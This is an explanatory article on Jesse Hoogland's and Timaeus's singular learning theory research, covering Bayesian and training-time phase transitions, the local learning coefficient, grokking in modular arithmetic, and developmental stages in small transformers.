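# Jesse Hoogland on phase transitions and stagewise development in neural network training

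## What a phase transition is in Bayesian theory and in training

Jesse Hoogland argues that a neural network learns in distinct stages, each with its own pattern of internal change, rather than improving smoothly. Hoogland explains these stages using singular learning theory (SLT), the mathematician Sumio Watanabe's theory of Bayesian learning for models in which many parameter settings compute the same function.

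According to MATS's profile *Jesse Hoogland*, Hoogland has a background in physics and is co-founder and executive director of Timaeus, a non-profit that applies SLT to AI safety. Hoogland did little of the research alone. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, and George Wang of Timaeus are frequent co-authors, and some of the most important results come from papers Hoogland did not write.

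A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. The loss measures the network's error on data, and the loss landscape is the loss viewed as a surface over all possible settings of the weights. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual training method, moves across this surface in small steps, each changing the weights to lower the loss on a small batch of data.

A large language model's total loss mostly falls smoothly during training, but some abilities appear within a short stretch of it, such as in-context learning, the ability to use earlier parts of the input to predict later parts better. Induction heads, which contribute to in-context learning, are attention components that find an earlier occurrence of the current token (a word or piece of a word) and predict whatever followed it. If "Ada Lovelace" has appeared in a text, an induction head makes "Lovelace"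 more likely after the next "Ada". Grokking is generalisation that appears long after a network has fitted its training data.

### Two meanings of the term

Researchers often call such changes phase transitions, a physics term for changes like water freezing after a small drop in temperature. In SLT, the term has a precise mathematical definition that does not refer to training.

Instead of training one network, Bayesian inference assigns a probability to every weight setting and revises those probabilities as data arrive. The revised distribution is called the posterior. In a regular model, where each setting gives a different function, the posterior narrows steadily around the best setting in the shape of a bell curve. Neural networks are singular models, and SLT predicts that their posterior can sit in one region of weight space until the amount of data reaches some critical size, then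 move almost entirely to another region. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, call this jump a Bayesian phase transition.

A training-time transition happens to one network during one run. Typically the loss plateaus and then drops, and the network's weights end up in a new arrangement. Chen and colleagues call this a "dynamical transition" and define it using critical points, where the slope of the loss is zero in every direction. In a transition, training moves the weights from near one critical point to near another, with no other critical point in between.

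A Bayesian phase transition does not imply a transition between the same regions during training. The posterior's probability can shift from one region of weight space to another, however far apart they are, without passing through the weights in between. SGD has to move in small steps, and a ridge of high loss between the regions may block it for the whole run. The posterior also changes only as the number of samples grows, while an SGD run can change the weights a great deal by passing thousands of times over the same thousand samples.

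A commenter on *Announcing Timaeus*, the organisation's 2023 launch post, wrote that the posterior's jump is a first-order phase transition in the sense of statistical physics, that the change during training belongs to the theory of dynamical systems, and that the link between them is "not obvious". Hoogland wrote in *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick* (2023), an introduction to SLT, that the relation between Bayesian inference and SGD was the biggest source of doubt about the theory's usefulness. Murfet said in a 2024 interview for AXRP's episode *31* that nobody had rigorously justified the step from one process to the other. The later conjecture that most training-time transitions are Bayesian ones therefore depends on experimental evidence.

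### Free energy and the trade between fit and complexity

SLT explains the posterior's jumps with a quantity called free energy. The free energy F of a region of weight space is minus the logarithm of a sum over all the weight settings in that region. Each setting contributes its prior probability times the probability it assigns to the data. A region's share of the posterior is proportional to e^(−F), so the region with the lowest free energy has the most posterior probability.

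Watanabe proved that for large amounts of data

F = nL + λ log n + lower-order terms.

Here n is the number of data samples, L is the average loss per sample at the region's best weight setting, and log is the natural logarithm. The local learning coefficient (LLC), λ, measures complexity, with lower values meaning simpler solutions. The lower-order terms include one that grows like log log n and a constant that depends partly on the prior.

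The two main terms grow at different speeds. Because nL grows in proportion to the data and λ log n far more slowly, complexity can decide the matter when data are scarce, and fit decides it when they are plentiful. Suppose region A has L = 0.20 and λ = 5, and region B has L = 0.10 and λ = 25. B fits twice as well and is five times as complex. Leaving out the lower-order terms gives these values:

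| Samples n | F of region A | F of region B | Larger share of the posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 234.5 | 272.7 | A |
| 1,457 | 327.8 | 327.8 | equal |
| 2,000 | 438.0 | 390.0 | B |

The change is abrupt because probability depends exponentially on free energy. At n = 1,400 the free energies differ by only about 4.9, but this makes A some 130 times as probable as B. By n = 1,500, B is about 42 times as probable as A. A 7 per cent increase in the data has reversed the odds, although both free energies changed smoothly.

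The crossing point depends on the ratio of the complexity gap to the loss gap, here 20 divided by 0.10, and on the terms left out of the formula. If B's constant term were higher than A's by 10, the crossing would move from about 1,457 to about 1,572. This is a weakness in applications, because the formula holds as n goes to infinity and real datasets are finite. Murfet conceded on AXRP that unknown lower-order terms could in principle prevent the predicted transitions even in toy systems, so experiments were needed to check whether they occur.

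### What the local learning coefficient measures

The complexity that λ measures reflects degeneracy, the extent to which weights can vary without changing the loss, rather than the number of weights. Some degeneracy is present everywhere in a network. For example, doubling a ReLU unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones doesn't change the network's function, because a ReLU outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive inputs through unchanged. The degeneracy that matters most for SLT is the kind that differs between regions, because this difference allows one solution to be simpler than another within the same network.

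*The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) defines the LLC using the volume of weight settings that are near a local minimum of the loss and have a loss within some tolerance ε above that minimum. As ε shrinks, the volume shrinks in proportion to ε^λ, where the exponent λ is the LLC, with an extra logarithmic factor in some geometries.

Their two examples have only two weights each. For the loss w₁² + w₂², a round bowl, the low-loss area is proportional to ε, so λ = 1. For w₁²w₂⁴, the loss is zero along both axes and the area is proportional to ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. If the tolerance ε is made sixteen times smaller, the low-loss area shrinks to a sixteenth of its size for the bowl but only to half for the degenerate surface.

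This also explains the λ log n term in the free energy. Roughly, n samples rule out weight settings whose loss exceeds the minimum by much more than 1/n. The remaining volume is about (1/n)^λ, and its negative logarithm is λ log n. Hoogland and Stan van Wingerden, in *You're Measuring Model Complexity Wrong* (2023), compare the tolerance to a falling sea level. A broad, shallow basin makes up most of the flooded area until the water reaches its floor, then dries out almost at once, leaving water only in the deeper, narrower basins.

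In simple cases, where the loss rises quadratically in some independent directions and stays flat in the rest, the LLC (λ) is half the number of quadratic directions. A minimum with ten quadratic directions has λ = 5, and one with eight quadratic directions and two flat ones has λ = 4. In a regular model the loss rises quadratically in every direction, so λ is half the number of weights. Hoogland and van Wingerden stress that curvature alone gives the wrong answer for networks, because two surfaces can both have zero curvature at a point but differ in their higher-order terms, and so have different learning coefficients.

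Nobody can measure these volumes directly in a network with millions of weights. Lau and colleagues start instead from the free energy formula, which rearranges to λ ≈ (F − nL) / log n, and replace the intractable F with an average that a computer can sample:

estimated λ = (n / log n) × (average loss of sampled weights − loss at the starting weights).

The sampling starts at the trained weights and uses stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which takes steps much like those of SGD but adds random noise and a pull back towards the starting point, so that the walk stays local. It also divides the influence of the loss by log n, as the substitution for F requires. The estimate is low where the landscape is highly degenerate, because the walk can move around without raising the loss much, and high where almost every direction raises the loss.

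Estimates of the learning coefficient can be checked in deep linear networks, which have no nonlinear units, because the mathematician Miki Aoyagi has derived their exact coefficients. Lau and colleagues matched those values closely in networks of up to 100 million parameters. They had no true value to compare with for ResNet18, a standard image classifier, so they relied on differences between similar training runs. On AXRP, Murfet likewise placed more trust in changes in the estimate for language models than in its absolute size.

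The estimates also depend on settings the researcher chooses. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) reports that the sampler needed tuning to be numerically stable. Its five experiments used step sizes from 0.00001 to 0.003, a three-hundredfold range.

A more basic difficulty is that the definition of the LLC assumes the starting point is a local minimum, meaning that no nearby weights have lower loss. If the network is still on a slope, the sampler can drift downhill until the average loss is below the starting loss, and the formula then returns a negative complexity, which has no meaning. A network in the middle of training is usually not at a minimum, so *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used the estimator outside its definition when it later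 tracked the LLC through a whole run.

### The toy model of superposition

Chen and colleagues, including Murfet, found a single network small enough to show both kinds of transition. Hoogland is not an author of their paper but is listed in its acknowledgements for giving feedback. The network is a version of the toy model of superposition, which Nelson Elhage and colleagues introduced in 2022 to study how a network stores more features than it has dimensions.

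The main experiments use six input features and two hidden dimensions. Each input has one active feature, with a strength between 0 and 1. The network compresses the six numbers into two, then uses those two to approximate all six. It has eighteen parameters, with two weights and one bias for each feature. A feature's two weights define an arrow in the plane. Arrows that point in similar directions interfere, so the layout of the arrows largely determines the loss.

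Regular polygons turn out to be critical points of this loss. In the 5-gon, five arrows of equal length point to the corners of a pentagon, and the network does not represent the sixth feature. The 6-gon represents all six. There are also many variants of the square, which differ in their biases, and in total Chen and colleagues catalogue 18 families of critical points. For three of them they could derive the LLC exactly:

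| Critical point | λ | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 5-gon | 7 | 0.06874 |
| 5-gon with a positive bias on the unused feature | 8.5 | 0.06180 |
| 6-gon | 8.5 | 0.04819 |

The step from the 5-gon to the 6-gon fixes one more arrow and its bias. This removes three free directions, each removal adding one half to λ, so λ rises by 1.5. With the loss gap of 0.02055, the free energy formula places this Bayesian transition at n = 601.

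To test this, Chen and colleagues sampled the posterior at a range of dataset sizes n, with ten datasets for each size, and sorted the samples by the number of corners their arrows formed. 6-gons became more common than 5-gons between n = 600 and n = 700.

That is a good match for an asymptotic formula at such a small n, but it depends on a lower-order term. The prior favours small weights and the 6-gon needs larger ones, which adds 2.75 to its free energy relative to the 5-gon's. Without that constant, the predicted crossing falls to about 445. Chen and colleagues calculated the constant from the prior and did not fit it to the result. However, they say that such terms are poorly understood and that they assumed the prior supplies the leading part. Below n = 400 their sorting of samples became unreliable, and they advise against reading much into the comparison there.

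The SGD experiments used a fixed set of 1,000 samples. In one set of runs, the network started close to a square to make transitions easier to see; in another, 400 runs started from random samples of the posterior at n = 100. The loss settled on plateaus at the values given in the catalogue of critical points. Sometimes a run moved from one plateau to another, for example from a variant of the square to a simpler-looking square and then to the 5-gon. Each time the loss dropped, the estimated LLC jumped. The appendix plots every run that made a transition, which was seven out of 30 random seeds.

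The same polygons organise the transitions in the Bayesian posterior and in SGD training, and both kinds of transition move towards lower loss and higher complexity. The individual transitions match less well. Posterior sampling confirmed a transition from the 5-gon to the 6-gon, but SGD runs that reached the 5-gon never went on to the 6-gon. This is despite the formula giving the 6-gon more than a thousand times the 5-gon's share of the posterior at 1,000 samples. Chen and colleagues say that the move may be possible but improbable at any one step, and that the two kinds of transition have no necessary relation.

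They propose a weaker link in the opposite direction, the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis that whenever SGD moves from one critical point to another, a Bayesian transition between the same two points exists at some dataset size n. Their free energy curves support this for six of the eight transitions they saw in training. The other two cases are inconclusive because the curves would cross at such a small n that a slight error in λ or the constants determines whether they cross at all. The test is fairly easy to pass, because the curves must cross if the loss falls, λ rises and the constants are equal. The hypothesis therefore comes close to restating the pattern of opposing staircases. A stricter version also requires the antecedents of successive training transitions to occur at increasingly large n, and the observed sequences fit that too.

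## 2023: the hypothesis that structure forms in phase transitions

Hoogland first connected SLT's phase transitions with neural network training in January 2023, in *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick*. Physicists define a phase transition as a discontinuity in a derivative of the free energy. Hoogland describes a phase transition in learning as a discrete change in the geometry of the loss landscape around the network's weights.

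This geometry changes because networks gain and lose degeneracy as they learn. Hoogland's simplest example is a neuron that has no effect because one of its weights is zero. If that is the outgoing weight, the incoming weights can take any value without changing the output. Once training makes the outgoing weight nonzero, the incoming weights affect the output, and the network becomes more complex without gaining any weights. Hoogland argued that SGD could trade accuracy against complexity in this way without performing Bayesian inference. However, the post did not derive this for SGD, and Hoogland doubted this step of the argument most.

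### The July 2023 agenda

Six months later, Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel, Murfet and van Wingerden (2023) turned the idea into a research programme in *Towards Developmental Interpretability*. They proposed following the transitions that form a network during training, much as a developmental biologist studies an organism from the embryo onwards, whereas most interpretability research examines the finished network.

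Their working hypothesis was that enough of a network's knowledge forms in phase transitions for researchers to organise the study of networks around them, though they did not believe that all of it forms this way. They also conjectured that most of the changes during training that researchers call phase transitions are phase transitions in SLT's sense.

Either claim could be true without the other. Most structure might form in sudden steps unrelated to the Bayesian posterior, or every sudden step might have a Bayesian counterpart while most structure forms gradually.

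Hoogland and colleagues cited five earlier studies in support of the hypothesis. Two were on induction heads and the toy model of superposition. In a third, Thomas McGrath and colleagues examined the chess-playing network AlphaZero at many points in its training and found that many human chess concepts became readable from its internal activity during one fairly short period. In their quantization model, Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed that networks learn discrete skills, starting with the most frequently useful, and that many small jumps add up to a smooth fall in total loss. James Simon and colleagues showed that some image models trained on unlabelled data learn the dimensions of their internal representation one at a time, in separate steps.

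These three studies support stepwise learning to different degrees, and Simon's steps are the clearest. None tested whether a Bayesian posterior changes in the same steps, so they are evidence for the working hypothesis but not for the conjecture.

The authors supported the conjecture mainly by arguing that the same loss landscape shapes both the posterior and the path of SGD. They acknowledged that physics has no meaningful notion of a phase transition in a single particle, which a single SGD run resembles. A common cause makes some relation between the two likely but does not determine which one, as the mismatched transitions in the toy model of superposition show.

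Hoogland and colleagues also hoped that transitions would look alike across different networks. Physicists find this universality in second-order transitions, where a system changes continuously through a critical point. The posterior's jump is a first-order transition, so the analogy with physics gives little reason to expect universality.

### Four ways the agenda could fail

Hoogland and his coauthors listed four ways they could be wrong. Transitions could be too rare, with induction heads forming in one but almost everything else developing gradually. They could be too frequent, with some of the weights always in transition and no good way to choose which changes to study. They could be so large that each involves most of the network and is as hard to understand as the whole. Or the structures they produce could be too isolated from one another for researchers to combine them into an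 account of the final model.

Their evidence was against transitions being too large. Earlier experiments had shown that networks can perform very well even when training changes their weights only within a space of very few dimensions. However, moving in a single direction can change every weight, so these experiments do not show that a transition stays within a small part of the network.

It is harder to test whether transitions are too infrequent. In *You're Measuring Model Complexity Wrong*, Hoogland and van Wingerden expected transitions in larger models to be common but "hidden". The total loss averages over many thousands of subtasks, so a new circuit that helps with one may barely change it. This is plausible, but it means a smooth loss curve is not evidence against the hypothesis. Testing the hypothesis requires another measure, and the LLC was their main candidate.

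The July agenda allowed six months to collect examples of transitions and check them against structures that researchers already understood. In October 2023, *Announcing Timaeus* still said that the strongest critique its authors knew of was uncertainty about how common transitions are and whether they make a good target for alignment.

### Why sudden changes matter for safety

The alignment researcher John Wentworth commented that the case for the agenda was stronger than its presentation suggested. He argued that a model changes slowly enough between transitions for observers to extrapolate its behaviour, but that this extrapolation fails at a transition. On this argument, transitions would be worth detecting even if they produced only a small part of a network's structure.

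Hoogland and van Wingerden made a similar argument in October, writing that "most of the risk" lay in sudden, undesired changes. A reader then asked why dangerous capabilities should appear suddenly. Hoogland's narrower reply was that not all of them need to, but the ones that do are more dangerous because nobody can anticipate them, so they are the most important place to start. This is a reason to study transitions first, but not evidence that dangerous capabilities arise in them.

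The safety argument also depends on detecting a transition in time. In a comment on *Towards Developmental Interpretability*, Murfet called training and test performance lagging indicators. In the toy model, the learning coefficient seemed to show earlier that a transition was under way, but Murfet did not know whether this was early enough to catch structure as it began to form.

### Grokking: a sudden result with gradual causes

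The reader who questioned Hoogland had pointed to grokking, where test accuracy jumps but the change inside the network appears gradual. Alethea Power and colleagues reported it in 2022. They trained small transformers on tables of modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock, and held back some entries for testing. In their most dramatic example, division modulo 97, the network fitted its training data in under a thousand steps but took nearly a million to do equally well on the held-back entries.

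In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out the algorithm inside a one-layer transformer that had grokked addition modulo 113. The network represented numbers as waves of a few frequencies and combined them using trigonometric identities. The researchers could then measure how well the algorithm worked alone by keeping only those frequencies in the network's output, and how far the network still relied on memorisation by removing them.

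Both measures changed gradually, well before the test loss fell. The network memorised its training data in roughly the first 1,400 epochs (passes through the data) and built the general algorithm over the next 8,000. The test loss dropped only after that, as weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, removed what was left of the memorised solution. Software Wrighter Lab's *ML Frontier #05* (2026) describes this as a competition between two circuits, in which memorisation dominates early while the general solution slowly forms.

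Google's PAIR research group found the same pattern in a simpler task, where the answer depended on a few digits in a sequence and the rest were distractions. The test loss fell sharply, but most of the weights moved smoothly from one solution to the other. The drop came when weight decay removed the last weights attached to the distracting digits. Grokking disappeared under other choices of model size, weight decay or amount of data.

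Hoogland replied to the reader that grokking is "a very specific kind of phase transition", and that induction heads and in-context learning are a more typical case. He also said that a subnetwork can grow steadily without its effect on the overall computation growing steadily.

For example, suppose the general circuit gives the right answer a score that rises steadily from 0 to 10, while leftover memorisation gives a wrong answer a constant score of 6. The network switches to the right answer when that answer's score passes 6, although nothing inside the network has changed suddenly. If many test questions have similar thresholds, accuracy jumps.

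Hoogland's second answer therefore reconciles gradual growth with a sudden result, but it gives little support to the working hypothesis. That hypothesis is about how structure forms, and the structure in Nanda's network formed gradually.

Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, explained the delay without SLT. They plotted loss against the overall size of the weights. The training loss is L-shaped, staying low once the weights are large enough, while the test loss is U-shaped, low only in a middle range. A network that starts with large weights can therefore fit its training data quickly but fail on new data until its weights shrink into that range. If weight decay shrinks them slowly, generalisation comes late.

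### The learning coefficient in modular addition

At a hackathon in October 2023, Nina Panickssery (then Rimsky) and Dmitry Vaintrob estimated the LLC for this kind of task (*Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition*). They compared networks trained on addition modulo p with networks of the same design trained on random tables, which have no rule to discover.

For addition, the LLC estimate grew in proportion to p, at about 8p. For random tables it grew with p², and up to p = 25 it matched the number of memorised entries apart from a constant offset. Leaving out the offset, these patterns give about 184 for addition and 423 for memorisation at p = 23. The theoretical minimum for addition was 4p, half of what they measured. They suggested that the relevant solutions contain at least two copies of the algorithm. The estimate hardly depended on the number of copies. At p =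 53, different runs learned between four and seven copies, but their estimates were within about 10 per cent of one another.

Panickssery and Vaintrob also tracked the LLC during training. To keep the sampler from drifting towards lower loss, they allowed it to move only at right angles to the loss gradient. The estimate followed the test loss closely, although they computed it from training data alone. One reader was not convinced that the curve showed where generalisation began, because the falling training loss could explain the early rise in the LLC. The total size of the weights can also follow much the same curve as the test loss in small modular addition networks, so the LLC's match with the test loss does not show that SLT explains grokking better than weight size does.

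In the discussion of *Announcing Timaeus*, Murfet cited the study as evidence for a Bayesian phase transition in modular addition. The evidence is indirect, because the experiments varied p, not the share of the table used for training. Still, the results suggest how such a transition could work. The complexity of memorisation grows by about one unit per example, while the complexity of the rule stays the same however many examples there are. If this holds for smaller training sets, memorisation is simpler below about 8p examples and the rule is simpler above that. For p = 53, the switch would come at about 424 of the 2,809 possible pairs.

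Grokking, however, happens while the training set stays the same. It also goes in the opposite direction from the standard example of a Bayesian transition, in which the posterior moves from a simple, less accurate solution to a complex, more accurate one. In grokking, the network moves from a higher LLC to a lower one.

The free energy formula can explain the direction. Both solutions fit the training data almost perfectly, so their nL terms are nearly equal and the formula favours the one with the lower LLC. But nothing in the formula changes as training continues on the same data, so if it favours the general solution at the end of training, it already favoured it during the long delay. Explaining the delay requires a theory of how SGD moves between the solutions.

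### Recent studies of the delay

In December 2025, *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* tested whether free energy could predict the length of the delay. Its author, Anish Lakkapragada, used the Arrhenius law from chemistry, in which the speed of a reaction depends exponentially on energy. He trained 500 networks on addition modulo 53, using 40 per cent of the pairs, and 168 of them grokked. The relation between the change in free energy and the delay had the expected sign, but R² was low, so free energy explained little of the variation.

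Even the expected sign is unclear, because the paper defines the change as free energy before grokking minus free energy after it, then takes this to be negative, which would mean that free energy rises when a network groks. The chemical law depends on the height of the barrier between two states, but the experiment used the difference in free energy between the end points. Lakkapragada leaves estimating such barriers to future work. A similar test on 60 toy models of superposition was inconclusive, because the slope changed sign depending on the method used to detect transitions.

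According to a footnote in the same study, a wide network that memorised a sine-wave task had a lower LLC than a linear model that generalised. A lower LLC is therefore not a general sign of better generalisation, and comparisons between different kinds of model need caution. This does not contradict the grokking results, which compare solutions within one architecture.

In March 2026, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues gave SLT a more limited role in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*. In their account, SLT ranks the solutions that fit the training data, while optimisation dynamics determine when the network switches between them. They trained two-layer networks on modular addition and averaged the results of their main experiment over 100 random seeds. The estimated LLC rose to a peak and then fell, while training accuracy barely changed and accuracy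 on held-out data rose sharply.

This measured fall is better evidence for the ranking than the formulas Cullen and colleagues derived. For their main setting, with p = 53 and 1,024 hidden neurons, the formula for memorisation gives an LLC of at most 27,136. The generic formula for the general solution gives 80,896, although the ranking puts the general solution lower. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the memorisation formula treats the first layer as frozen and counts only weights in the second. Cullen and colleagues also note that a trained network may effectively use fewer distinct neurons than it has. By their formula, the general solution would need to use no more than 343 of the 1,024 neurons to have an LLC below the upper limit for memorisation.

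A standard measure of the landscape's curvature followed the LLC closely through the grokking transition. They diverged only after accuracy levelled off, when the LLC kept falling and the curvature rose. In this experiment, measuring the LLC as well as curvature therefore did little to help detect the transition. *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (2024), which measures complexity by compressing the network, adds evidence that regularisation matters, since networks trained without it stayed in the complex, memorising phase.

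Vaintrob has since argued that SLT gives the wrong explanation for modular addition, even though the LLC estimates are informative. In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, Vaintrob accepts that Watanabe's formula holds when data grows without limit and the number of weights stays fixed, but real networks have so many weights that they may never come near that limit. The formula also relies on exact degeneracy, which even a small imperfection in how a network represents the rule can remove.

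Vaintrob's main example is modular addition with a squared-error loss, where mean-field theory predicts the free energy accurately by treating each neuron's weights as a random draw from one shared distribution. To a first approximation, each neuron contributes a fixed amount to the free energy, and no basin around a singular point controls the total. The resulting coefficient is irrational, whereas SLT's learning coefficient must be rational. Because the mean-field result is about Bayesian learning, this objection would remain even if someone proved that SGD behaves like Bayesian inference.

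Cullen and colleagues reported one result that fits this picture. The final LLC of their networks grew in proportion to the number of hidden neurons, although networks of every width learned to generalise. They attribute this to the geometry of the solutions, but a fixed contribution from each neuron would produce the same pattern. Panickssery and Vaintrob had found a much weaker dependence on width in their networks, so the pattern may depend on the architecture or the loss function.

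Vaintrob nevertheless praises Timaeus's experiments and regards the LLC estimate as a thermodynamic measurement, like heat capacity, that can be useful whether or not singularities explain its value. On that view, changes in the LLC could reveal stages in training even where SLT's formula does not apply.

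## 2024: stages in small transformers, and a change of terms

Hoogland had called induction heads and in-context learning the typical case of a training-time transition. The main evidence for that case came from *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), in which Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tracked 34 transformers, the type of network behind most language models, through training. They measured in-context learning by comparing a model's loss on the 50th token of a text with its loss on the 500th, since a model that uses earlier text should do better on the later token.

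The gain was under 0.15 nats (the unit of loss when it is calculated with natural logarithms) until the models had trained on about 2.5 billion tokens. By 5 billion tokens it had reached about 0.4 nats, and it stayed there for the rest of training in both large and small models. A gain of 0.4 nats means that a model typically gives the correct token about one and a half times as much probability late in the text as early on. Induction heads formed in the same window, when the loss curve also had a bump. The curve flattened steadily everywhere else.

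Olsson and colleagues also changed the models to test whether the heads caused the improvement. An induction head depends on an attention head in an earlier layer to copy information about each token into the next position. One-layer models therefore cannot form induction heads, and they never learned much in context. When the researchers changed the architecture so that one layer was enough, one-layer models did learn in context, and deeper models learned to do so earlier. Removing the induction heads from small attention-only models eliminated almost all of their in-context learning. For the largest models, the evidence is mostly correlational.

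This is good evidence that one abrupt change occurs, but not that it is typical. Structures that leave a bump in the total loss are unusual. In *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) called the emergence of in-context learning "the most conspicuous example" of structural development in deep learning. They set out to find what else happens during training, using a method that does not require knowing in advance which structure to look for.

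### Two models and a way to divide their training

The study has six authors. According to the contribution statement in a later version, *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2025), Murfet had the idea of dividing training by degeneracy, Hoogland led the regression experiments and Wang led the language experiments.

The language model has two layers with eight attention heads each, about 3 million parameters, and none of the other processing layers found in most transformers. It trained for 50,000 steps on about 5 billion tokens. The regression model has about 50,000 parameters and trained for 500,000 steps on synthetic problems. Each problem has up to eight examples, and each example's output is a weighted sum of four input numbers plus noise. The weights in this sum differ between problems, so the model can predict well only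 by inferring them from the earlier examples.

Hoogland and colleagues estimated the LLC at saved checkpoints, mostly every 100 steps for the language model and at 190 points for the regression model. They smoothed the estimates with a Gaussian process, a statistical method for fitting a curve through noisy points. Then they calculated the curve's slope against the logarithm of training time, because the LLC changes more slowly as training goes on. They marked a stage boundary wherever the slope was zero or close to zero.

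The reason for choosing plateaus is an analogy with Bayesian learning. The posterior rests in one region of weight space before moving to another, so a pause in the LLC might mark a similar rest between two changes in the network. The method found five stages in each model:

| Stage | Training steps | Change in loss | Change in LLC | Main change found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Bigrams (pairs of adjacent tokens) |
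| LM2 | 900–6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Common longer sequences (n-grams) |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | Previous-token heads |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | Induction heads |
| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | None |
| LR1 | 0–1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 | Best prediction without context |
| LR2 | 1,000–40,000 | −2.21 | +149 | In-context learning |
| LR3 | 40,000–126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 | Weights collapse in the final layer |
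| LR4 | 126,000–320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 | Collapse spreads to earlier layers |
| LR5 | 320,000–500,000 | −0.029 | +3.56 | None |

### What changed in each stage

After fixing the boundaries, Hoogland and colleagues looked for changes in behaviour and structure that coincided with them. The boundary at step 900 of the language model's training has the clearest support. Around that step, the model's predictions came closest to the frequencies of bigrams in the training text, within 0.3 nats of the best possible score. Deleting the model's information about token positions had almost no effect on the loss until then, but it did afterwards. The model also then improved greatly on common sequences of three and four tokens, which require that information.

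In LM3, two heads in the first layer began to attend to the preceding token. In LM4, two heads in the second layer became induction heads, and the model learned to use its context, as Olsson and colleagues had found. The stages before LM3 add a sequence of simpler strategies to their account.

The regression model also began without using context. In LR1 it learned to predict roughly zero for every input, which is the best guess when the unknown coefficients average zero. In-context learning developed over the course of LR2, which also accounted for most of the fall in loss. Early in that stage, the model got better at predictions near the start of a problem but worse at later ones.

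LR3 and LR4 together lasted 280,000 steps, more than half of the run, and the LLC fell throughout. The model kept improving slightly on typical problems but got worse on those with unusually large inputs. Many of the weights in its normalisation layers, which rescale the signals passing through the network, shrank to zero even though training included no penalty on large weights. This makes the network more degenerate, as in Hoogland's 2023 example of a neuron with a zero weight. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that this explains part of the fall in the LLC, but their argument requires the weights to be exactly zero. They don't know whether the shrinking weights account for the whole fall.

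### Repeats and comparisons

Hoogland and colleagues trained each model from five random seeds. All five language runs had stages LM1 to LM4, and all five regression runs had all the regression stages, with little variation. The stages may still depend on the set-up, and Hoogland and colleagues do not claim that other transformers develop in the same way. They suspect, for example, that their small vocabulary of 5,000 tokens made the plateau after the bigram stage more prominent, because each bigram is more common when the vocabulary is small.

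For the regression model, they also compared the LLC with two measures of curvature based on the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. These measures revealed only one of the four boundaries. From about step 20,000 the curvature fell while the LLC was still rising, and around step 120,000 it began to rise while the LLC was falling. Here the LLC clearly provides information that the curvature measures don't, whereas in the grokking experiment of Cullen and colleagues the two moved together through the transition. The LLC has a smaller advantage over the loss curve, which plainly shows two of the four boundaries.

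The 2024 version included another check, called essential dynamics, which tracks the model's outputs instead of its weights. Hoogland and colleagues reduced the outputs to their three main directions of variation and looked for points where the path through training turns sharply or circles around a fixed point. In the language model these points came at about 7,000 and 17,700 steps, close to the LLC boundaries at 6,500 and 17,000. The match was weaker in the regression model, where the points came at 2,500, 34,500, 106,100 and 168,900 steps and the LLC boundaries at 1,000, 40,000, 126,000 and 320,000. Random walks can produce similar turns, and later versions left this method out.

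Other researchers have found ordered phases by looking directly at what transformers learn. Edelman, Tsilivis and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, trained transformers on sequences in which each token depends only on the one before. The models first predicted every token with equal probability, then used the frequencies of single tokens in the context, then moved rapidly to the correct solution, which is based on pairs of tokens. The simpler solution appeared to delay the final one. *Beyond Induction Heads* (2025) describes several phases, each with its own circuit, in a task where the model must infer a rule from examples. These results support the idea that networks learn in an ordered sequence, whether or not degeneracy explains the order.

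### From phase transitions to developmental stages

In its February 2024 progress update, Timaeus wrote that the newly discovered transitions "are not necessarily fast when measured in SGD steps", so it had begun to call them developmental stages. It expected enough important structure to form in such stages for the research programme to work, but did not expect all structure to form this way.

That month Hoogland put the claim more strongly. In the abstract of a talk at the Topos Institute, a mathematics research organisation, he asks whether networks learn gradually or in "sudden, discontinuous shifts". His answer, in *Probing the Developmental Landscape of Neural Networks* (Hoogland, 2024), is that development "occurs through distinct developmental stages". This leaves the question open, because a stage can be distinct without being sudden. For example, stage LM4 takes up 17 per cent of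 the language model's training run, and LR4 takes up 39 per cent of the regression model's.

An appendix to the 2024 paper defends the new term on mathematical grounds. In a phase transition, a system moves rapidly from near one critical point to near another as some control variable passes a critical value. The variable can be something other than ordinary time. Biologists, for instance, describe days-long transitions in developing cells using a developmental time inferred from the cells.

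In SLT the control variable is the number of samples. For a training run, Timaeus says only that the relevant timescale is not the number of steps. This leaves the claim of rapid change untestable, because any gradual rise looks like a jump on a timescale that advances slowly enough during the rise. A test would need a measure of developmental time that is independent of the change being timed.

There is still good reason not to define a transition by its speed in training steps, because that speed depends partly on how training begins. In *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* (2026), a transformer learns to predict line breaks, and starting it with smaller weights slows the transition. The paper also reports signs of escape from a saddle point, a critical point from which the loss falls in some directions. Those signs are evidence for a transition regardless of its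 speed.

In *Stagewise Development in Neural Networks* (2024), the post that accompanied the paper, Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge that the loss of realistic models does not pass through a series of plateaus and that its slope never gets close to zero. The language model's stages therefore do not meet Chen and colleagues' definition of a transition between critical points. Hoogland's team works from the hypothesis that at a boundary between stages, the model is at a critical point for some subset of the data, though not for the data as a whole.

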